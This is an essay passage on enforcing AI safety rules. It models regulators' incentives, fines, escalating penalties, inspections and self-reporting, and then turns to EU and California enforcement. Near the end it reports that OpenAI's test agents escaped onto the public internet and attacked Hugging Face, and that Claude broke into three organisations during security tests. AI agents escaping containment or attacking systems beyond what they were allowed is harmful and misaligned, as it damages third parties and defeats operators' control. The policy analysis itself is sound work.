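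The effect of the lag depends on the risk of disaster. At low risk, mutual restraint fails however short the lag. At high risk, it can survive any lag, because each company has enough reason to avoid a disaster whatever its rival does. At intermediate risk, restraint can hold only if the lag is below a cutoff, provided the risk stays within a certain limit however far ahead the companies get. Even then, both companies racing is also a possible equilibrium.

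The cutoff is sensitive to the risk of disaster, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a company's own profits by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, both companies discount the future at 30 per cent a year, and safety advances at half speed. If being ahead of safety carries a constant disaster risk of 7.5 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a cutoff of about 2.7 years. If the risk is 6 per cent, the cutoff is about ten and a half months.

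The model has no regulator, and the punishment for cheating is a race that endangers everyone. A fine would be safer, but detection lags cause the same problem. In the running case, suppose each month that a breach stays hidden adds 5 to the value of the firm's lead. After a year, g is 80 and a fine must be at least 200 to deter the firm. If the agency needs more than 19 months to discover breaches, deterrence requires a fine above 287.5, which the agency wouldn't impose.

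The agency can respond by finding breaches sooner or by taking away the lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal work before deployment. To remove the lead, the agency could bar the firm from releasing its next model for a period as long as the breach. That works only if the firm can't use the wait to train a better model, so the order may have to limit training too.

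### What each kind of penalty costs

Penalties of the same size to the firm can differ greatly in what they cost the agency and everyone else.

| Penalty | What the firm loses | What the agency has to bear | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money, often years later | Appeals, and protest that grows with the amount | Few people, unless the firm goes bankrupt |
| Daily penalty | Money, until the breach ends | Regular checks on whether it has ended | Few people at first |
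| Restriction on a model | Some sales, and time | Experts to write the order and monitor it | Customers who wanted the blocked feature |
| Market withdrawal | All sales of the model | Urgent court hearings and heavy protest | Everyone who relies on the model |
| Loss of public contracts | Government income and some prestige | Negotiations with the departments that use the model | Public services during the change of supplier |
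| Personal liability | Managers' money, freedom or careers | Proof of what each person knew and did | Customers, if nervous managers delay useful products |

In the running case, deterring the firm takes a loss of at least 50, and the agency can accept an L of at most 23. The agency can therefore use a deterrent penalty only if each dollar the firm loses costs the agency no more than 46 cents. Suppose a market withdrawal costs the firm 10 a week and the agency 6. Five weeks would deter the firm but cost the agency 30, which is more than it can accept. A ban on new customers might cost the firm 5 a week and the agency only 1, because existing users keep their service. Ten weeks would also cost the firm 50 but would cost the agency only 10, well within its limit.

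Daily penalties rise with the length of a breach, so a firm that has decided to break a rule still has a reason to keep the breach short. Heyes explains this advantage in discussing marginal deterrence. A flat fine of 100 gives a firm that is going to miss one week of tests no reason to run the other seven. If each missed week saves the firm 2.5, a penalty of 6.25 per week would deter it from skipping any. Daily penalties also help after the agency has proven a breach. The firm is then almost certain to pay for each further day, so the daily amount only has to exceed what the firm gains by waiting another day.

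Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, noted that employees and officers had become more common targets of environmental penalties. But a company can weaken personal liability by compensating its managers for the risk. Suppose a manager who approves an untested release faces a personal fine of 5. If p is 0.4, he expects to lose 2. The company gains 20 from the release, so it can offer him a launch bonus of 3, and he approves it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, show that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties in this way, whether the penalties target the company or the managers.

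If contracts can always shift the burden, the total penalty matters, but not how the law divides it between the company and its staff. Personal liability then helps mainly when the company can't pay. The start-up can lose only 30 of the required 50, so managers who could pay 20 between them would cover the rest. A ban on running an AI company may also deter managers of rich firms, since few bonuses would make up for a lost career.

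Admati and colleagues also find that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase harm, because it makes misconduct more profitable. In the running case, a firm that reports its own breach is certain to pay the reduced fine, so that fine has to be at least 20 or the breach will be profitable. It also has to be less than 40, the expected cost of keeping quiet under a fine of 100, or nobody will report. The discount should therefore be between 60 and 80 per cent.

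### Starting small and escalating

An agency can use a range of penalties. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed arranging them as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the base. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the base because firms would know that the regulator could impose the harsher penalties.

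Some evidence from US workplace safety supports this approach. Scholz (1997) reports that plants became safer after being penalized, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. Regulators who mostly cooperated with firms, and punished rarely but severely, reduced injuries more than those who relied on deterrence. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* points out that the cooperative approach implicitly assumes firms are willing to obey legitimate laws. Studies have found that cooperation is important where enforcers and firms deal with each other often, as an AI regulator and the few large developers would.

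Escalation can also work on firms that care only about money. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model to explain why many firms obeyed pollution rules even though fines were small and inspections were rare. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) sets out the model and tests it with the following figures, which are separate from the running case.

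| | Good group | Bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine | 50 | 300 |
| After an inspection | A firm in breach moves to the bad group | A compliant firm has a 90% chance of returning to the good group |

Suppose complying costs 200 per period. In the bad group, the expected fine is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would breach. But if it complies, it has a 45 per cent chance each period of returning to the good group, where breaching costs it an expected 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm in the bad group therefore complies, because it expects total costs of about 877 if it complies until the regulator releases it and 1,500 if it never complies. Economists call this effect leverage, because the regulator gets more compliance than the fine alone would produce.

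The scheme depends on giving compliant firms a good chance of returning to the good group. If a compliant firm had only a 10 per cent chance of return after an inspection, complying in the bad group would cost about 1,737, and the firm would breach all the time. Even with a 90 per cent chance, the firm spends only about 31 per cent of its time in the bad group and breaches whenever it is in the good group, so the scheme is not enough for a regulator that wants tests before every release.

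Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make these choices for money. On the terms above, the model predicts that students would never comply in the good group and always comply in the bad one. In fact, they complied 11 per cent of the time in the good group and 63 per cent in the bad one. Across the experiment, students broke the rules more often as complying became more expensive or release from the bad group became less likely, but their behaviour changed more gradually than the model predicts.

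Harrington assumed that all firms were identical and that the regulator knew their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result may fail without these assumptions. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation for the same facts, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. An AI regulator might, for example, overlook a late report from a developer that runs all its tests.

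The agency can also deter the first breach by making close supervision expensive for the firm. In the running case, suppose the first fine is only 20, but the firm then spends three years under supervision that costs it 15 a year in staff time and delayed releases. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the supervision adds about 37 to the penalty. The total of 57 is enough to deter the firm, although the fine itself causes an L of only 1.6. The agency needs enough inspectors to carry out the supervision, or the firm will expect to lose only the 20.

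### Escalating fines under the Clean Air Act

The best estimate of what escalation achieves comes from the enforcement of American air pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency designates serious or repeat offenders as high priority violators, who then face more inspections and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher for the same total fines. It also estimates that keeping damage at its existing level without escalation would require 519 per cent more in fines.

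An earlier version of the study, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes how this works at a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a closed valve caused a leak, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, the regulator doubled the fine. Fines stayed higher until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it returned to normal supervision in 2013.

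To estimate the effect nationally, Blundell and colleagues used over 2.3 million quarterly observations of individual plants from 2007 to 2013. They estimated how likely regulators were to inspect, fine or reclassify a plant in each situation, then worked out which costs would explain when plants chose to invest. On average, plants behaved as if an investment cost as much as a $480,000 fine, and as if each quarter as a high priority violator cost as much as a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines. The status is therefore a penalty in itself, possibly because it damages a plant's reputation.

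With these costs, they simulated how plants would respond to other fines. When every violator faced the same fines and total fines stayed constant, the number of high priority violators rose to nearly 23 times its actual level, and regulators had to do 120 per cent more inspections. Making fines escalate faster than they already did had little effect.

These results come from a model, since no regulator tried the alternatives. Blundell and colleagues lacked detailed pollution data for most observations and had to assume that plants correctly understood how regulators behaved. They also simulated different fines while holding fixed how regulators inspected. The gains might be smaller for AI, because a developer that skips its tests can release a model and earn most of the profit before any escalation begins, whereas a polluting plant usually stays in business for years and has to deal with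 the regulator throughout.

### An untested top step

Critics of graduated regimes can object that firms may never see the regulator use its harshest penalty. If an agency has sent warnings and small fines for years but has never withdrawn a model, a developer may reasonably doubt that it would. The lower penalties then deter much less. A firm that gains 20 by skipping its tests will keep skipping them if it expects fines of 30 and nothing worse, because its expected loss from each breach is only 12.

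However, a top step only has to be a penalty that deters the firm and that the agency would use, such as a fine of 250 or ten weeks without new customers. It doesn't have to be the harshest penalty in the statute. Even an untested threat can deter firms that are unsure whether the agency would carry it out, as in Kreps and Wilson's model.

The agency can also use a high step once to set an example for all firms, as Shimshack and Ward (2002) suggest. But Shimshack and Ward (2018) note that keeping up the same threat costs the regulator more against frequent violators, because it has to carry out the threat more often. A determined developer could use up the agency's money and political support before the agency reached the top step.

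The Clean Air Act doesn't settle the matter, because regulators there used the higher steps routinely. More than 1 per cent of plants were high priority violators at any time, and their fines averaged about 13 times those of ordinary violators. A new AI regulator will have no such record. If it withdrew a start-up's model, the largest developers would learn little about how it would treat them, since L would be far higher in their cases. A better first test would be to restrict a large developer briefly after a clear breach, for example by barring it from taking new customers for two weeks.

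## Binding the regulator in advance

Several of the later examples assumed that the agency's benefit from a sanction, b, had risen to 33. A legislature has to make that change. In the original running case, b is 15, k is 10 and L is 8, so the agency's benefit falls 3 short of k + L.

### Delegating to someone who wants to punish

The legislature can raise b by handing the decision to an official who gains more from sanctions than the government does. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, analyse this for income tax audits. In their model, the government can make binding promises only about totals, because the public can't verify how it divides the audit budget between taxpayers. If the government runs the audits itself, such promises aren't enough to achieve what full commitment would. It can achieve that result by appointing a manager and paying him by a simple formula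 based on the same totals, even though he has no better information than the government.

The formula could reward the head of the AI regulator according to the share of proven breaches that end in a sanction. If the reward is worth 3 or more to him, b reaches 18 and the gap closes.

A government that appoints a strict regulator can still weaken enforcement by underfunding it. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, mention a model by Sanchez and Sobel in which the government underfunds its tax auditor because it cares about who pays the tax as well as how much it collects. A government that wants both AI safety and AI investment might likewise appoint a strict regulator but give it too few staff to enforce the rules.

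Rewards are also harder to design for a large staff than for one manager. Di Porto and colleagues give an example in which the best policy is to audit many of the firms that report income below some threshold and none of the rest. Every firm that cheats reports exactly the threshold, so none is caught. Auditors rewarded for the evasion they uncover will therefore ignore the policy and audit firms at the threshold, but without any reward they won't audit at all.

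How much commitment matters depends on what the auditors want. Di Porto and colleagues fitted their model to audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks labour taxes, and found that its auditors' choices were consistent with trying to catch as many cheats as possible. In their simulation, a central policy that INPS could commit to would have raised only about 5 per cent more revenue, partly because INPS already collected over 80 per cent of the theoretical maximum. An agency whose staff want to catch offenders may therefore lose little by being unable to commit, whereas the agency in the running case deters nobody.

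### Protected budgets and terms of office

Part of L is the official's fear for his job and his budget. Suppose this fear accounts for 3 of the 8. A fixed term, during which a minister can't dismiss him, and a budget set for five years would then reduce L to 5. The agency would break even on the case, which is just enough for it to punish. The remaining 5 comes from lost investment and harm to customers, which these protections don't reduce.

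Firms still know when a fixed term ends, but a board whose members leave in different years avoids a single final date.

A protected budget helps with inspections too. If the agency can spend the money only on inspections, skipping one no longer frees 3 for other work. The budget has to be large enough for a busy year. Yim (2009), in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, points out that how much an auditor must set aside depends on how it draws its sample. If an AI regulator drew each of 50 yearly releases separately, with a 22 per cent chance each, it would need 14 or more inspections in about one year in five. If it drew exactly 11 of the 50, each release would still face a 22 per cent chance and the agency would never need more than 11 inspections. For cases where the number of suspicious filings varies, Yim proposes a sample that grows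 with that number up to a fixed ceiling.

A government may still cancel money that a legislature has set aside. Yim notes that the US tax authority received about $10 billion for 2005 and $10.5 billion for 2006, and that the government cancelled $80.6 million and $104.6 million of this because the authority hadn't committed it. Those cancellations were only about 1 per cent of the totals, but a government would be more tempted to cancel an inspection fund that went unspent because firms were complying.

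Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997) presents a model in which audits are more likely when the party ordering them can't commit than when it can. A high inspection rate therefore doesn't prove that the agency has committed itself to anything.

### Mandatory penalties, deadlines and published reasons

If the law makes a fine mandatory for every proven breach, the agency cannot drop the case to avoid its loss of 3, so the firm can no longer count on leniency.

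The agency can still avoid finding proof. If it inspects and uncovers a breach, it now loses 3 on the visit and another 3 on the compulsory case, whereas it loses nothing by not inspecting. A mandatory penalty on its own therefore works only where evidence arrives without the agency's help, as when an employee publishes the logs. The agency may also decide that the logs fall short of proof, or that the breach was technically a milder one. The law can limit this by tying the fine to a fact that needs little judgement, such as a firm's failure to file test logs by the release date.

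Rigid penalties will sometimes be wrong. A firm whose testers fell ill might pay the same fine as one that never hired any. The law could let the agency waive a fine if an outside body checks the facts and agrees, provided that body doesn't answer to the same minister as the agency.

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when it passes. If a case lapses after six months, an agency that wants to drop it only has to wait. If instead a standard fine takes effect after six months unless the agency publishes its reasons for closing the case, the developer is fined even if the agency does nothing.

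A duty to publish reasons for dropping a case deters the agency less over time because the embarrassment wears off. An earlier example set the harm to the agency at 5. The first notice may make the news, but by the tenth the harm may be less than 3, especially if the agency can write "insufficient evidence" each time. The notice should therefore include the inspector's recommendation and the evidence for it. Giving others the right to challenge the notice in court would keep the harm from fading.

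### A second enforcer and private suits

Giving another body the power to punish raises p. Suppose a firm would gain 20 by breaking the rules, and sees a 12 per cent chance that the AI agency will fine it 100 and the same chance that a consumer authority will. Neither threat alone is enough to deter it, but together they bring its expected loss to 24. Even if the AI agency never acts, its inaction does less damage when the second body answers to different politicians. With an L of 2 instead of 8, that body would gain 3 by bringing the case.

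Overlapping powers can also lead each body to leave enforcement to the other. If the second enforcer expected only half the credit for a case, its b would be 7.5, which is less than the k of 10, so it would not bring the case. Naming one body as the lead and letting the other take over after a fixed period would reduce the problem.

Private suits go further, because claimants do not answer to a minister. Suppose an untested model fails and costs a hospital 30. If the hospital has an even chance of winning that sum and its lawyers cost 8, it expects to gain 7 by suing. Its suit may also expose the firm's logs, which spares the agency an inspection. But skipping tests does not harm anyone immediately, so there may be no one who can sue until the accident that the tests were meant to prevent. A law could entitle every customer to a fixed sum when a firm releases an untested model, but this risks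 the excessive enforcement that Landes and Posner described. Firms could also settle quietly or ban lawsuits in their contracts, unless the law forbids it.

### Deposits and approval before release

With a deposit, or bond, the firm pays before training or release and gets the money back once the agency has confirmed that the tests took place. This lowers k, because the agency holds the money before it has to decide anything, and the firm has to fight to get it back. A deposit also solves the problem of collecting from foreign firms and start-ups.

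If the agency would miss fake logs one time in five, a firm that breaches loses its deposit 80 per cent of the time, so a deposit of 25 deters it from pursuing a gain of 20. A start-up with assets of 30 could pay this deposit, though it would have only 5 left to operate with. If the agency holds the money for a year at 5 per cent interest and the firm discounts the future at 25 per cent, the deposit costs an honest firm 4 in present value.

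Much depends on who keeps the money when the agency does nothing. If the firm gets it back automatically after 90 days, an agency that dislikes conflict will let the deadline pass. If the state keeps it until somebody has checked the release, the agency has to check every release instead of a fifth of them, and honest firms wait for their money if the agency falls behind.

A profitable licence can serve the same purpose as a deposit. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) models a government that limits competition among auditors so that they earn unusually high profits, and threatens to revoke the licence of any auditor caught helping with tax evasion. In this model, taxpayers stay honest even with few audits. Applying this approach to AI developers would mean higher prices and fewer competitors. Revoking a large developer's licence would also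 cause a much bigger political row than keeping its deposit.

Prior approval does the most to put the burden of inaction on the firm. A developer that hasn't run its tests can't get permission, so an agency that would never have dared to fine it only has to withhold approval. If the firm releases the model anyway, the agency has to prove only that the release was unapproved. If this simpler proof reduces k to 3, the agency gains 15 − 3 − 8 = 4 by punishing.

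But the agency now faces the pressure before the release instead of after a breach. If it expects blame worth 5 later for approving an untested model, and angry phone calls worth 8 now for holding it back, it will approve the model. A rule that counts the agency's silence as approval after a deadline would fully restore the original problem. Review also imposes a cost on honest firms. Each week of testing costs 2.5 in the running case, so a four-week review adds 10 to the cost of every compliant release.

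### Firms that report their own breaches

A lower fine, r, for firms that report their own breaches can reduce the need for inspections without encouraging more breaches. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows this in three steps.

1. A firm that has breached pays r if it reports and expects to lose pF if it keeps quiet. It reports when r ≤ pF.
2. The agency sets r equal to pF. A firm deciding whether to breach now expects to lose pF whether or not it later reports, so it breaches only if g is above pF, exactly as before.
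3. Firms that have reported need no inspection, so the agency inspects the same share of a smaller group.

Suppose there are 100 firms, F is 100, p is 0.4 and ten of the firms would gain more than 40 from a breach. Those ten breach with or without self-reporting. Without it, the agency inspects 40 firms at a cost of 120. With it, and with r set at 40, the ten report themselves and the agency inspects 40 per cent of the other 90, or 36 firms, at a cost of 108. The saving is 10 per cent, equal to the share of firms that breach, so it is small where most firms comply.

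The saving can be much larger when the authorities know about a harm but not who caused it because, as Kaplow and Shavell observe, one confession then ends the whole search. This could apply if an AI system damaged a computer network and nobody knew which developer had built it. Kaplow and Shavell also advise reducing the penalty more when the authorities have less evidence. A firm that reports the day after a leak should therefore get a smaller reduction than one that reports before anyone suspects a violation.

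The method fails when p is near zero. At a p of 0.02, a firm that keeps quiet expects to lose 2, so it will report only if the reduced fine is 2 or less. A firm that gains 20 from skipping its tests would still profit after paying that. If the agency raised r to 20 to make breaches unprofitable, the reports would stop. Processing reports also costs money. Kaplow and Shavell put the net saving per breach at pc − (1 − p)d, where d is the cost of collecting a payment. With c at 3 and p at 0.4, self-reporting saves money if d is below 2. At a p of 0.02, d would have to be below about 0.06.

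Self-reporting makes the agency's last move easier but its inspections harder to keep up. A confession might reduce k from 10 to 2, so the agency would gain 5 from the case even with L at 8. But if every guilty firm confesses, only innocent firms are left to inspect. An agency that inspects only to find breaches would then stop inspecting, p would fall to zero, and firms would stop confessing. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this problem by assuming that the authority chooses p in advance and keeps to it.

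### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees who report breaches can create the chance of detection, p, that gives a firm reason to report itself. Suppose six people at a developer know about the skipped tests, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling the agency. The chance that at least one does is 26 per cent. If protection from dismissal doubles each person's chance to 10 per cent, the combined chance rises to 47 per cent. If the full fine, F, is 100, the firm would then prefer to report itself at any reduced fine up to 47.

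Legal protection may not change those chances much. A firm can find another reason to dismiss someone, and engineers in a small industry may worry more about their next employer than their present one. A share of the fine can compensate employees for that risk, though it might also tempt them to delay reporting a breach until it has grown.

If the agency still loses 3 by bringing the case, it won't act on a tip, and employees will probably stop taking the risk of reporting. Sending a copy of every tip to a second enforcer makes tips harder for the agency to ignore.

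### Charging providers to enter the market

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer scheme that aims to make non-compliant providers choose to stay out of the market. A provider pays a fee to enter and then picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, depending on how its system performs on the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant provider can't expect to recover its fee under any licence, while every compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one.

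In one experiment, Singh and colleagues set the fee at 15 and the most a provider can earn at 250. If a licence pays 250 to a provider that passes a test and nothing to one that fails, a non-compliant provider with at most a 6 per cent chance of passing by luck expects to earn no more than 15. That is no more than the fee, so it gains nothing by entering. A compliant provider that passes 80 per cent of the time expects to earn 200. The regulator doesn't need to see inside the model or be certain about any single provider.

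Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if mixing non-compliant systems always produces another non-compliant system and the set of failing test results includes its boundary. Many sensible rules don't meet the mixing condition. Suppose a rule requires a system to be right at least 65 per cent of the time for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90 and 50 per cent, another 50 and 90, so both fail. A provider that picks between them at random for each user scores 70 per cent for both groups and passes without improving either model. A rule about the average across the groups would avoid this, since both models and the mixture average 70 per cent. Checklists often break the mixing condition too, because failing any one item makes a provider non-compliant. The regulator can ban the mixtures as well, but it then shuts out some providers that meet the requirement.

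The experiments are small. In one, two image classifiers distinguished land birds from water birds. The classifier that had learned to rely on the background never earned back its fee, while a better-trained one reached the maximum. This is quite different from testing whether an advanced model can help with a cyberattack.

The mechanism still needs an agency that is willing to act. It has to collect the fee, run tests that providers can't prepare for, and stop a provider from earning more than its licence allows. It also has to punish anyone who sells without a licence, and b, k and L affect that decision as before. Singh and colleagues assume that providers are rational and care about what they earn under the licence. If early release also gives a firm a lead worth 20, a non-compliant firm will pay the 15 and enter. The fee would have to be higher, or the licences less generous, to account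 for that lead.

### The case for discretion

Most of these devices limit the agency's judgement, and that judgement may be worth keeping. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether it is, working with the pollution board in Gujarat.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the experiment, which covered 960 heavily polluting plants. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to extra inspections and left 479 under the board's normal practice. Each plant in the first group was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another inspection in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year. Because the assignment was random, inspectors couldn't choose which plants received the extra inspections.

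The rate of inspection doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the board also cited the treated plants for violations twice as often, yet was no more likely to penalise them. The board followed up random inspections in the same way as those it chose itself, and it often punished extreme violators, but the random inspections found fewer of them.

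Duflo and colleagues then used the results to estimate a model of how the board picked its targets. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations that assume the board was trying to cut pollution as much as it could, an inspection the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The board achieved this with poor information about the plants, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

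The ratio gives a rough test of when a rule requiring random inspections is worth having. If an inspection the agency chooses does three times as much good as a random one, ten chosen inspections do as much good as 30 random ones. The rule is then better only if the agency would otherwise make fewer than a third as many inspections as the rule requires. The agency in the running case would make none, so it needs the rule.

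Letting the regulator choose whom to inspect probably helps less with AI. The Gujarat board could compare hundreds of plants, and a dirty plant usually stays dirty long enough for inspectors to return. A regulator with six developers has little to compare, and a developer that knows it has a good reputation can guess that the inspector will go elsewhere. Industry influence also makes discretion more dangerous, since a captured agency can use its discretion to ignore violations. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum number of random inspections by law and let the agency choose the rest. Fines for clear breaches, such as a missing filing, can be automatic, but someone has to judge whether tests were thorough.

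### A redesign of the running case

Suppose developers make 50 releases a year in total. Under the original figures, the agency never punishes, so all 50 go out untested. The legislature makes four changes. Their costs are invented and given in millions of dollars.

| Change | What it does | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms file dated test logs and a copy of the tested model | k falls from 10 to 6 | 25, paid by firms |
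| The agency's head gets a fixed term and a five-year budget | L falls from 8 to 5 | None directly, but ministers lose some control |
| A public lottery picks 11 releases for inspection, with money reserved for that purpose | The chance of inspection becomes 22 per cent | 33 |
| An audit office publishes how many of those inspections took place | Skipping one embarrasses the agency | 2 |

The first two changes make punishment worthwhile, because the agency now gains 15 − 6 − 5 = 4 from a proven breach. They wouldn't be enough alone, because if the agency could choose its own inspection rate, firms would breach in three releases out of four in equilibrium. Each inspection costs the agency 3, and catching a breach gains it only 4. The lottery fixes the inspection rate, so a firm that skips its tests gains 20 but expects to lose 22, and it therefore runs them.

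The changes cost 60 a year, and the tests cost firms up to 20 per release, or 1,000 in total. If an untested release causes an expected 50 of harm to the public, the rule prevents 2,500 of harm, for a net benefit of 1,440.

That calculation assumes perfect inspections and no defeats in court. If inspections find skipped tests only six times in ten, and courts uphold four fines in five, the lottery has to pick 21 releases instead of 11. Inspections then cost 63, which is still small next to the harm prevented. The agency's own margin is much smaller. With b down to 12, it gains only 1 by punishing, so a slightly angrier minister would stop it. The budget also runs out after five years, and a firm planning a release for the sixth year will want to know whether the next government intends to renew it.

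## Applying the checks to the EU and California

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The European Commission and California's attorney general both had to decide how to respond. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three organisations during security tests. By early December, California had sued OpenAI, and the Commission was still studying both companies' answers to its questions.

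Neither authority publishes figures for b, k or L, so any ranking of them is a judgment that others could reasonably dispute.

### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models and imposes extra duties on those whose models carry the greatest risks. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, these providers must assess and reduce the risks of developing their models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

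That ceiling is very high compared with the gain in the running case, but a large firm could gain much more from a breach. An invented firm with annual sales of $40 billion would face a fine of up to $1.2 billion. If a breach were worth $20 million, one in 60 would have to end in the maximum fine to cancel the gain. But if releasing eight weeks early raised the firm's sales by a tenth for those weeks, it would take in an extra $615 million. If half of that were profit, about one breach in four would have to end in the maximum fine to cancel the gain.

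*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. The European Commission can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including access to its source code and weights (the numbers it learned in training). It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Both powers should raise λ, the chance that inspecting a guilty firm proves the breach, because the firm can't easily offer a restricted version of the model or watch the tests and prepare for the next ones.

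In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It can do so based on a prima facie finding, meaning one that looks right on first examination. An ordinary fine takes longer because the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and give the provider access to the evidence.

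### What the Commission has done so far

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technologies, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts on 9 October. On their advice, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November.

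In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

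Punto Informatico had already called the October requests an investigation, but the Commission has to open formal proceedings before it can fine anyone. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period.

### Models still in testing

OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and the AI Act has exemptions for research and development. Some legal experts cited by Punto Informatico therefore think the Act doesn't cover models that are not yet on the market. A Commission official read the Act more broadly. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued differently that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

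The two readings would deter different things. On the official's reading, a firm can't be fined for careless test security unless a model gets out, so punishment depends partly on luck. On the other reading, the Commission could punish the carelessness itself if it found out in time.

According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, OpenAI said the models involved in the attack included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that it had not released. If GPT-5.6 was on sale in Europe, the Commission could base its case on a model that the Act plainly covers. OpenAI might reply that the version in the test was not the one it sold. The attack also came before the Commission's fining power began on 2 August, so a court might have to decide whether the Commission can fine earlier conduct. The Commission could more easily punish a failure to assess risks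 if that failure continued past that date.

All this makes a case more expensive and its result less certain. Even an agency with b = 33, k = 10 and L = 8 would lose 1.5 by bringing a case it had only a 50% chance of winning.

### What the Commission gains and loses by acting

The Commission would probably benefit a lot from bringing a first case. Developers don't yet know how it will use its new powers, and in Kreps and Wilson's model a reputation is worth most when many rounds are still to come. If the Commission took no action after an attack that made headlines around the world, firms might reasonably think it even less likely to act on a poor risk assessment.

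A fine would probably also cause the Commission serious political trouble. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the investigations could increase tensions with the United States. The Commission both decides on the fine and negotiates trade for the whole EU, so it would have to deal with any tariffs that followed. An independent agency would give those tariffs less weight.

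American retaliation might also depend more on whether the Commission acts than on the size of the fine. If so, the harm from retaliation would be roughly fixed, which lowers the highest fine the Commission would be willing to impose, as happens when a state depends on the firm it would punish. Bloomberg does not link the possible delay until January to pressure from Washington. The Commission may simply need more time, since it had received the replies less than two weeks earlier.

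In my judgment, the Commission will most likely open proceedings and settle for binding commitments on test security. The Act lets it make a provider's promises legally binding, and the regulation lets it reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them. This would burden the Commission much less than imposing a large fine. It would deter others only if the burden of keeping the promises and being supervised outweighed what a firm had gained from careless testing.

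### Staff, experts and deadlines

The regulation sets no minimum number of evaluators or evaluations, so developers can't calculate their chance of an inspection. But the Commission can keep a standing list of outside experts and appoint them without a new selection procedure. This lets it add experts faster than it could by hiring, which matters if several firms break the rules at once.

The Commission chooses these experts, which avoids the main fault of the ordinary audits in Gujarat, where each plant chose its auditor. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint someone who has had such a contract, which may be necessary in a field with so few specialists. But the regulation contains nothing like Gujarat's surprise repeat readings or its pay for accuracy, so a careless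 expert risks little besides damage to their reputation.

Commitment is the weakest part of the European system. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" open proceedings, and it has no deadline for opening or finishing them. Since each investigative step restarts the five-year limit, the Commission can take up to ten years to impose a fine, plus any time the case spends in court. At the 25 per cent discount rate used earlier, a fine that arrives ten years after the breach costs the firm only 11 cents on the dollar.

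Once the Commission opens proceedings, it can end them only by a formal decision, which makes it harder to drop a case quietly. If the original complaint came from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must also hear that company's views before ending them. Neither requirement applies if the Commission never opens proceedings, so the easiest way for it to avoid a case is to go no further than asking questions.

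### What SB 53 requires

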